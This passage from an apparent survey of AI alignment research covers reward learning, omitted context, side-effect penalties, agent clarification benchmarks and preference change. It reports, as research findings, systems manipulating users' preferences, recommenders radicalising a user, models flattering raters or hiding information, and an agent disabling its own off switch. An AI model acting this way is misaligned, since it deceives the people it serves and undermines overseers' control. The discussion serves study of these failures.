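A common method of learning rewards produces this error. People watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better clip in each pair, and the method assumes they compare the rewards within the clips. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. If two clips start in the same place and each shows a single step, the choice depends on how promising the two resulting states look. The method then treats that promise as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough such comparisons, the method learns the value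 function, apart from a constant. In the three-state task with ε = 1/100, this leads to the worst result for any M above about 1.01.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must climb a ladder on the way to a key that completes the level. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts of good therapy. Early in treatment, a therapist may ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then gradually lengthen the time. If the system earns reward for each short success, and no further reward once the patient recovers, it may never ask the patient to wait longer than a minute. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to match their exact definition of conflation.

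The designer falsely believes that people judge a clip only by the rewards it contains. The failure can occur even when the people making the choices are right. In the three-state proof they value every state correctly, and vegetables may well be good for Alice. The designer's mistake is about people and would be a mistake whichever agent trained on the result, so the failure belongs under false beliefs about the world. If the people judging the clips are also wrong about what leads to what, the learned reward will favour a means that doesn't lead to the end they want.

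### Separating false beliefs from preferences

To avoid both errors, a system has to work out which parts of a choice reflect what the person wants and which reflect what they believe. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this is possible if people choose in a certain way.

In one hypothetical example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and has to compare two clips. In clip A, the robot moves to the left edge of a grid and incurs a penalty of 1. In clip B, it moves towards the treasure on the right and incurs a penalty of 2. The person prefers clip A because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. One existing method assumes that people know how the environment works and judge each action by how far it falls short of the best available one. A system using this method has a correct model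 of the grid, so it infers that the person wants something at the left edge.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by adding up its rewards and then adding V(s), the person's own estimate of what will follow from its final state s:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s)

The learned value function V can be completely wrong. The system learns both the reward r and V from the choices. The false belief about wrapping raises V at the left edge but does not change r.

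Rewards and V can be separated because some comparisons cancel V. If two clips end in the same state, V adds the same amount to both scores, so the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Someone who prefers to reach the left edge in one step rather than three shows that steps have negative reward, whatever they think lies beyond the edge. Comparisons between clips with different endings can then reveal V.

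The general result, called the Alignment Theorem, relies on two axioms. The first is that a reward function can express the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that in this imagined future the starting point does not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. If both axioms hold, some pair (r, V) fits all the person's choices, and in every such pair r expresses their true preferences.

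These conditions allow mistakes about what happens after a clip, but not about what happens during it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Lang and Forré's evaluator, who misjudges what the robot hand did. It also doesn't cover a user whose beliefs change between comparisons, since a single V has to fit all the choices.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents an earlier method that works from ordinary behaviour rather than comparisons. The method describes each possible person by their preferences, their beliefs, how strongly they favour immediate rewards, whether they foresee their own temptations and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each person would be to behave as observed, then uses Bayes' rule to find which descriptions are most plausible.

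In one example, someone walks to a vegetarian café by a long route instead of taking the short one past a doughnut shop. They may be avoiding temptation, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the neighbourhood noodle shop was closed. The program keeps both explanations and links each preference to a belief. The route suggests a strong liking for noodles if the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if they knew it was closed.

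The kinds of error a program allows for can reverse its conclusion about someone's preferences. In one example, a person goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A program that allows only for random errors infers a preference for doughnuts. The full program, which also allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café and gave in to temptation on the other two occasions. Evans and colleagues asked people to judge similar routes, and their explanations covered much the same range as the program's. This suggests that the program's inferences about errors are roughly like people's, but it doesn't show that either are correct, because the walkers were imaginary and had no preferences to check against.

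Both methods assume a particular way in which beliefs and preferences combine to produce a choice. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. The paper describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes everything else that shapes behaviour, such as false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. An observer sees only the behaviour π = p(R).

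For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because one can always define a planner that produces π whatever the reward. The programmer's request therefore fits all of the following descriptions:

- they want a working script and wrongly think the package is missing;
- they want to make exactly this request and are perfectly rational;
- they want nothing at all and make the request regardless;
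- they want the script to stay broken and consistently act against their own wishes.

More observation can't rule out any of these descriptions. They all fit equally well even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. An agent also can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the agent's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

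Choosing the simplest description does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Given a program for any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour π, a few extra lines of code can compute π and then output "this person wants to do exactly π". This absurd description is therefore never much longer than the simplest one. The fourth description above needs only two more minus signs than the first, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

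These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. The researchers also conjecture, though they do not prove it, that a description most people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. But the result about minus signs shows that simplicity alone is not enough to distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

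In everyday life, people usually agree that the programmer wants a working script. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are ideas about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. No amount of observation could supply these assumptions. Marklund and Van Roy's two axioms are assumptions of this kind, as is the list of errors that Evans and colleagues built into their program. The practical question is which assumptions are weak enough to accept but still strong enough to help.

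One assumption is that people generally believe what their evidence supports. An agent that knows the programmer saw an error message but no list of environments can then infer the false belief without first deciding what the programmer wants. This assumption rules out most of the strange planners because it ties beliefs to evidence that is separate from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

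Another assumption is that people's choices reflect their wishes better once they know the relevant facts. An agent that assumes this can apply the source test to a real person by telling the programmer about the other environment and observing their response. If the programmer drops the request, reinstalling was only a means to an end. If they still want a fresh installation, perhaps because they suspect that the old one is damaged, the request was not based only on the false belief. Without the assumption, the agent would have no reason to treat this response as better evidence of the programmer's wishes than the original request.

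An agent can also ask people what they ultimately want, provided they can report it accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that they can, citing evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions. This probably matters little when the subject is a Python package, but it matters more for the smoker whom Evans and colleagues describe, who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Even if the smoker has no false beliefs, an observer still has to decide whether the smoking or the wish to quit shows what the smoker wants.

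## Omitted context

In one version of the disk case, the user knew the retention rule but never mentioned it. Information like this can be missing from an instruction for at least four reasons:

- It may be tacit, meaning that the specifier has never put it into words. As Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, preferences are easy to forget when the world already satisfies them. Few people think about wanting their vases intact until one breaks.
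- It may be costly to list. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats this as the normal case: in its 2026 model, the designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly.
- It may concern a situation that the specifier did not foresee, such as an object in a robot's path that was not there during training.
- The specifier may assume that the agent already knows it. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, developers write short prompts partly because they expect language models to fill the gaps with common sense, as a person would.

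An unforeseen situation counts as omitted context only when the specifier already has the missing information. For example, a designer who never imagined a vase in the robot's path still knows that vases matter.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. A complete contingent contract would specify what each party must do, and what they receive for it, in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall far short. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, even though the agreement looks complete.

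Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers cannot think of everything, and they may decide that further detail is not worth the effort. Just as some contract terms are useless because no court could verify them, some rewards are useless because no known technique can train an agent on them. Parties to a contract may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate or want a judge to settle the matter later. Similarly, a developer may release a system with a rough objective and plan to refine it.

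Incomplete contracts work fairly well because law and custom supply implied terms. Suppose someone hires a mover and pays her for each box she carries across a room. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around one in her path. She knows that breaking it would be wrong, and she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot with the same reward per box lacks this knowledge, and its reward gives it no reason to avoid the vase.

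Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution must let AI systems consult this outside structure of norms. The right answer depends on the circumstances, so they do not recommend building in a fixed list. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, the vase may not matter, unless it is sacred to the patients.

Their paper also draws on an economic result about agents with several tasks. Paying teachers according to test scores leads them to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may therefore produce better teaching. In such cases, a stronger incentive for the tasks the contract covers draws more effort away from the tasks it omits.

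### How optimisation drains what the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the person's utility U(s) increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. The agent's objective is a proxy that increases with J < L of the attributes and ignores the others.

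If the agent settles in a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum (the paper's Theorem 1). If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy score, so the agent would not have finished optimising.

The result may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is not:

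1. For every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.
2. An ignored attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility to or below any chosen level u, provided the ignored attribute's minimum is low enough for that u. This holds for every continuous proxy that increases with its attributes, whichever attributes the designer picks. If the first condition fails, an agent can fully optimise at least one proxy without this guaranteed loss.

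Consider a video site whose owner values advertising revenue R and users' well-being W, with R + W ≤ 4 and

U = 20 − 2^(−R) − 2^(−W)

Each extra unit of revenue or well-being is worth less than the one before. The owner rewards the agent only for revenue.

| R (the agent's score) | W | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 18.9 |
| 6 | −2 | 16.0 |
| 8 | −4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | −6 | −44.0 |

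The agent helps at first, so an owner who checked early would be pleased. If W cannot fall below 0, the agent stops at R = 4 and leaves the owner no worse off than at the start. If W can fall to −6, the result is disastrous. If U were 2R + W, a unit of revenue would always be worth more than the unit of well-being it replaced, so pursuing revenue would never hurt the owner. The first condition rules out this case.

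The theorem assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources and that the agent never stops optimising. It therefore applies better to a site that trades well-being for revenue than to a vase that an agent could avoid without using extra resources.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is for the agent to keep every ignored attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in utility, provided that the proxy ranks the remaining options correctly. On the video site, this would fix W at 4 and leave no room for revenue. The owner would be no worse off, but would miss the improvement to 19.5.

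The other is for the person to revise the proxy regularly. At each revision, they choose the attributes with the greatest sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), which measures how much utility an attribute adds per unit of resources. At the start, revenue is 16 times as sensitive as well-being, so the owner should reward revenue. At R = W = 2 their sensitivities are equal, and the owner should stop the agent. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often the person revises the proxy, and never reduces an ignored attribute without using the freed resources. If the agent might waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

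Combining the remedies can lead to the best possible state. In each round, the proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes while the agent holds all the others fixed. The person must still know how much they care about every attribute, so these revisions could help a designer who finds a full list too much work to write, but not one who has overlooked an attribute. Holding attributes fixed is also difficult, because the agent must protect things that nobody has named.

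### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. In its example, an engineer called Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt, but after deployment it encounters lava, which her reward does not cover.

The method represents a path ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and its reward by a weighted sum w·φ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights Alice stated, w\* the weights she intended, and M̃ the setting she designed for. The method assumes that she was more likely to choose weights that work well in that setting:

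P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ contains the average features of the paths the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular weights w are the intended ones:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Her test setting had no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever reward she wrote, and the weight on lava cancels out. Her reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, so the robot stays as uncertain about it as before.

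Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely as the reward for each lava cell, and each step costs 1. A direct path takes six steps and crosses two lava cells, while a detour takes ten steps. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take the direct path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the best worst case:

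ξ\* = argmax over ξ of [min over w of w·φ(ξ)]

In the worst case, the direct path scores −6 − 20 = −26 and the detour scores −10, so the robot takes the detour.

In simulated grids with lava in 5% of the cells, this method entered lava less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. It helped even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. The task was much harder when Alice's reward relied on a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

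The robot's caution applies to anything new, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the intended reward. Its main weakness for omitted context is that it assumes the stated reward is correct for the setting where Alice wrote it, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) observe in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. If a vase had stood in the robot's path during testing and Alice had forgotten it, the robot would take her silence as evidence that she did not mind the vase being broken. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm fails on the forgotten retention rule for the same reason.

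*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several settings. The designer writes a separate reward for each setting, and the robot combines them as independent evidence, so the designer doesn't have to find one reward that works everywhere. This probably does little for tacit preferences, because a designer who forgets vases in one room is likely to forget them in the next.

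### Penalties on side effects

Another approach is to discourage unnecessary changes, whether or not anyone has mentioned them. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

r(s_t, a_t) − β d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

The baseline s′ is a state to compare with the actual one, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the benefit of breaking a vase to save a few steps, but a robot can still break eggs to make an omelette.

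The choice of baseline can create new problems, which the researchers demonstrated in small grid worlds.

| Baseline | Test | What the penalty encourages |
|---|---|---|
| The state in which the agent started | A person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt | Removing the sushi so that nobody can eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt | Collecting the reward, then putting the vase back to break |
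| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Both | Neither of these |

The last baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, so the penalty must compare what would happen later with and without that action.

The measure d matters too. A simple version asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all states:

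d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (easiest). A room with three vases, each whole or broken, has eight states if everything else about it is ignored. The agent can reach all eight when every vase is whole. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach four of them, so d = 4/8 = 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can no longer reach seven, so d = 7/8. The simple measure gives 1 in both cases, so an agent that has already broken one vase has no reason to spare the others.

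In the experiments, relative reachability avoided all the bad behaviours when combined with the baseline that skips the latest action. With the baseline in which the agent never acts, versions that penalised only lost options led the agent to disable its own off switch.

The penalty works best when the task requires few irreversible changes. In the disk case, the user wants the agent to delete files, and deleting old logs is as irreversible as deleting records. The agent frees no space if β is high but may delete the records too if β is low. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, but someone then has to supply the missing information. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so the penalty would ignore coffee the agent spills while driving. Exact relative reachability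 also requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside toy problems.

### Preferences visible in the state of the world

Shah and colleagues look for the missing preferences in the robot's environment, which people have already arranged to suit themselves. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should do the same.

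The method imagines everything a person might have done before the robot arrived. For reward weights θ, the probability of finding the current state s₀ is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

where the sum covers every history of a given length T that ends in s₀. The method chooses the θ that makes s₀ most probable, assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the better action.

A simplified example shows why an intact vase is evidence that a person cares about it. Suppose someone who does not care about the vase has a 20% chance of breaking it each day, while someone who does care never breaks it. If the person does not care, the vase has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of surviving ten days. If the robot initially considers both kinds of person equally likely, seeing the vase intact after ten days raises the probability that the person cares to 1/1.11, or about 90%. After one day, that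 probability would be only 56%.

The robot then adds the inferred reward to the stated one, so θ_final = θ_inferred + λ θ_stated. Shah and colleagues compared this method with using the stated reward alone, penalizing any change from the starting features, and relative reachability with a baseline in which the agent never acts.

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
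|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the direct path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples with no stated reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as the reward asks | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied when the reward omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
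| Avoid a vase far from the person's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

A robot can infer tasks, as well as things to protect, from the state of its environment. In the battery test, one battery was missing and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that the person wanted the train to run. The penalties counted using a battery as an unwanted side effect.

The robot broke the distant vase because the person would never have walked near it, so its survival was no evidence that the person cared about it. When the robot did not know where the person had started, it avoided the vase, since some starting points would have taken the person past it. In the disk case, a folder that survived several clean-ups is probably valuable, but one on a server that nobody has ever cleaned may be there only through neglect.

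This also limits what a robot can learn from a messy room. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), which extends the method to simulated robots by working backwards from the observed state, points out that a room may be messy only because its owner is too busy to clean it. The original method also requires knowing how the world works and roughly how long people have been acting in it. If the robot thinks someone had 100 steps to pick two apples when they had far fewer steps, it will conclude that they don't care much about apples. Finally, the inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, while the stated reward favours a change. Adding the two may produce a poor compromise, and Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead ask about the conflict.

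### Unstated requirements in prompts

Language models have learned much about what people usually want, so they can often meet requirements that a prompt leaves unstated. To measure this, Yang and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, then checked whether three models' answers also met the other half.

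In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models guessed requirements about format much more often (70.7%) than those that applied only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when it was left out. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may guess better.

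A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop meeting it after an update. In comparisons between versions of the same model, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who leaves out a requirement because the model met it unprompted in testing is relying on a default that the next version may not share.

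Listing every requirement can also lower performance. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, performance fell by as much as 19%, because models struggled to follow so many instructions at once and some of the instructions conflicted. Many of the requirements developers wrote were also unnecessary, since models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told to. An automated search for the requirements worth stating improved accuracy and shortened the prompts by 43%.

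An agent can also look for missing context in its surroundings. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone tasks with requirements the user never states. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent should notice that the phone is set to stereo with the balance towards one side, and change both settings so that they both hear everything. Another task, "delete old documents to free up space", is similar to the disk case. A good agent would spare active projects and files with no backup.

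The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on tasks that risked irreversible harm, at 50.0%. The agents often failed because they acted without checking the calendar, the existing settings or other available information. More reasoning time did not help much.

These scores do not measure how often agents miss unstated requirements in everyday use. The researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and newer models have since replaced those they tested. The agents also could not ask the user questions.

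### Asking for the missing information

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps agents to ask for missing information. They took long tasks that agents could already do, removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and let some agents question a simulated user, who answered only questions about the missing pieces. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use.

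| Model | Full instructions | One piece missing | One missing, may ask | Two pieces missing | Two missing, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

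Asking for the missing information recovered much of the lost performance but never all of it. The researchers selected half of the tasks because agents consistently failed them without that information, which partly explains the size of the initial drop. The percentages are consistent with groups of 38 and 62 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

Agents have to notice that information is missing before they can ask for it, and this can be harder when the wording is vague than when the detail is left out entirely. When the researchers replaced a file's name with "the file", agents often made a confident but wrong assumption. Removing the phrase altogether could make the gap easier to notice.

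Each question also interrupts the user, delays the work and may reduce their trust in the agent. In principle, an agent should ask when the expected benefit outweighs these drawbacks. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a folder contains something the user needs, and replacing it would take 40 hours. Deleting the folder without asking has an expected loss of 48 minutes, so a question that takes five minutes is worthwhile. If replacing the item would take only ten minutes, the expected loss is 12 seconds and the agent should delete the folder without asking. Real agents are not very good at judging this. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Gemini models asked too few.

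In *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents questioned a simulated user before starting programming tasks, and their results often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions grew. The extra answers gave the agents irrelevant information to work with. The researchers trained a model, CLARITI, to ask only questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

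Telling a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their training method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps a fixed reference model predict the correct answer:

gain = log p(correct answer | request and reply) − log p(correct answer | request)

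If a reply raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the gain is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the reply contains nothing useful to the model, the gain is about zero. A separate reward is used to train the model when to ask, based on labels that mark which requests are ambiguous. This training therefore needs examples for which someone already knows both the right answer and whether the request was complete.

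An agent may have options besides asking at once or guessing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share one person's limited attention. In its purchasing test, an agent must choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver by an unstated deadline. It can ask for the deadline, search the purchase documents for it, or compare prices in the meantime, which does not depend on the answer. Searching could spare the person a question, but the documents also include outdated versions and requirements for other purchases.

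Agents can also remember earlier answers. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025) describes personalisation as the ability to work out what a user means without asking them. An agent that learned about the retention rule last month could protect the records this month without asking again, as long as the rule and the user's wishes haven't changed.

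## Preference change

An agent that still follows last month's instructions will serve a user badly if the user now wants something else. Preferences sometimes change on their own, as people age or their circumstances shift. Sometimes people discover or form a preference only when they see results, and sometimes the agent itself changes what they want.

### When a change causes a specification failure

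In the disk case, the agent did what the user wanted then, so it was not a specification failure when the user later wanted the files back. The user could not have written a better instruction at the time, although a backup would have helped.

A standing instruction can become wrong after the user gives it because their preferences change. Suppose a user tells an agent in January to order coffee every month, gives up coffee in March, and receives another bag in April. Most people who place a standing order mean it to last only while they want the goods, so the April delivery is a specification failure. Preference change is a more useful label for this failure than omitted context, though the missing condition could count as either. The user could hardly have listed everything that might lead them to cancel, but an agent can look for signs that they have changed their mind.

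Discovered preferences are harder to classify. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could interrupt at any point. Participants said they often left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent act against it. Guo and colleagues call such instructions underspecified, a term that covers two situations. The user may have had the preference all along, as someone who always buys the same brand does, or may have formed it only when the agent picked a strange one. One way to tell these situations apart is to consider whether the user would have named a brand if the agent had asked before starting.

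Asking people what they prefer can create a preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research showing that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. If a user who tells an AI to buy toothpaste doesn't care about brands at the time, any toothpaste satisfies the instruction and there is no specification failure, even if the user complains later.

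When the agent changes people's preferences, the failure usually has an earlier source. Suppose a developer rewards a video app for the time people spend watching, hoping that it will find videos they already like. Instead, the app learns to make them like whatever holds their attention longest. This is a specification failure even if every viewer ends up content, because the developer did not intend it. But the developer's own wishes never changed. If they didn't foresee that the app would find this strategy, they had a false belief about the agent. If they knew it might and didn't mention it in the objective, they left out context. The viewers' new tastes are a symptom of the failure, and they make it unusually hard to notice because the viewers no longer want to complain, though they are best placed to do so.

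An induced change is a separate source of failure only when it alters what the specifier wants. For example, an agent might persuade its user to replace a careful instruction with a careless one. The agent then does what the user asks, but the user would have objected before being persuaded.

### A decision process with changing rewards

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has states S, actions A and a set Θ of cognitive states that the person can be in. Its transition function

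T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step. A person in one cognitive state can also score steps that happen while they are in another. Someone can, for instance, object today to being happily manipulated next year.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects a person's evaluations, such as their beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues think that a new belief or a full stomach should generally not count as a change in reward, but they note that existing methods of learning rewards don't separate cognitive states from reward. The distinction matters for finding the source of a failure. For example, a programmer might drop a request to reinstall a package after learning about a second Python environment. Their belief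 has changed, but they still want a working script.

In a small example with two periods, an agent picks one of three series for a user and shows one episode on each of two evenings. The first episode may change the user's preferences, which then stay the same.

| Series | Value of an episode before the change | Value of an episode after the change | Total by initial preferences | Total by current preferences | Total by final preferences |
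|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Thriller | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Reality show | −2 | 9 | −4 | 7 | 18 |

The initial total scores both episodes by the preferences the user started with, and the final total scores both by the preferences they end up with. The current total scores each episode by the preferences the user holds that evening, so the thriller gets 4 + 8 = 12. The documentary has the highest initial total, the thriller has the highest current total, and the reality show has the highest final total. The agent already knows exactly how the user will react, so learning more about the user would not determine which total it should maximize.

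Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to hold. Treating preferences as part of the state of the world and writing a single reward function for the enlarged state does not remove the ambiguity, because someone would still have to decide which of the person's possible preferences to use when scoring each step. The most natural choice, using the preferences held at that step, is the one that leads the system to select the thriller.

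Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose news feed can show him conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob currently scores each exposure at −100 and each step without it at 10. As a believer, he would score an exposure at 100 and its absence at −100. In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want a nudge now, but would be glad of it once energised. Both problems have the same scores and transitions. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the feed to show Bob conspiracy theories, and a rule based only on the mathematics cannot treat the two cases differently.

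### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts and find a fault in each. One of these, ParetoUD, stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step | Can favour making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the agent's influence |
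| Initial reward | Those the person held at the start | Can lock people into old preferences or make them miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held at that step without the agent | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, with a ban on altering how preferences develop | Often permits nothing except inaction |
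| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Still favours influence that pays off at once, and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to pick it, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Real-time reward resembles the objective of recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time. In Bob's case, two steps of exposure give a total reward of −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone gives 20. Over three steps, exposure gives 100 and leaving him alone gives 30, so the system makes him a believer. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two sets of preferences and a predictable, one-way switch between them. If the changed person can give higher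 scores on average than the unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the switch.

Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but strengthens others. Clickbait, for example, earns more clicks today but makes users distrust the site later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead can account for this distrust.

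Training a model on people's ratings of finished answers resembles final reward, because the raters judge in retrospect. The model can then get higher ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them before they decide.

Initial reward corresponds to learning a person's preferences once and optimising them from then on. The agent can still have a reason to influence the person, even though the preferences it optimises are fixed. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that follows his initial preferences urges him to write, and keeps urging him after he has come to loathe it. Natural shifts reward has the same problem, because without the agent Derek would go on longing to be a poet.

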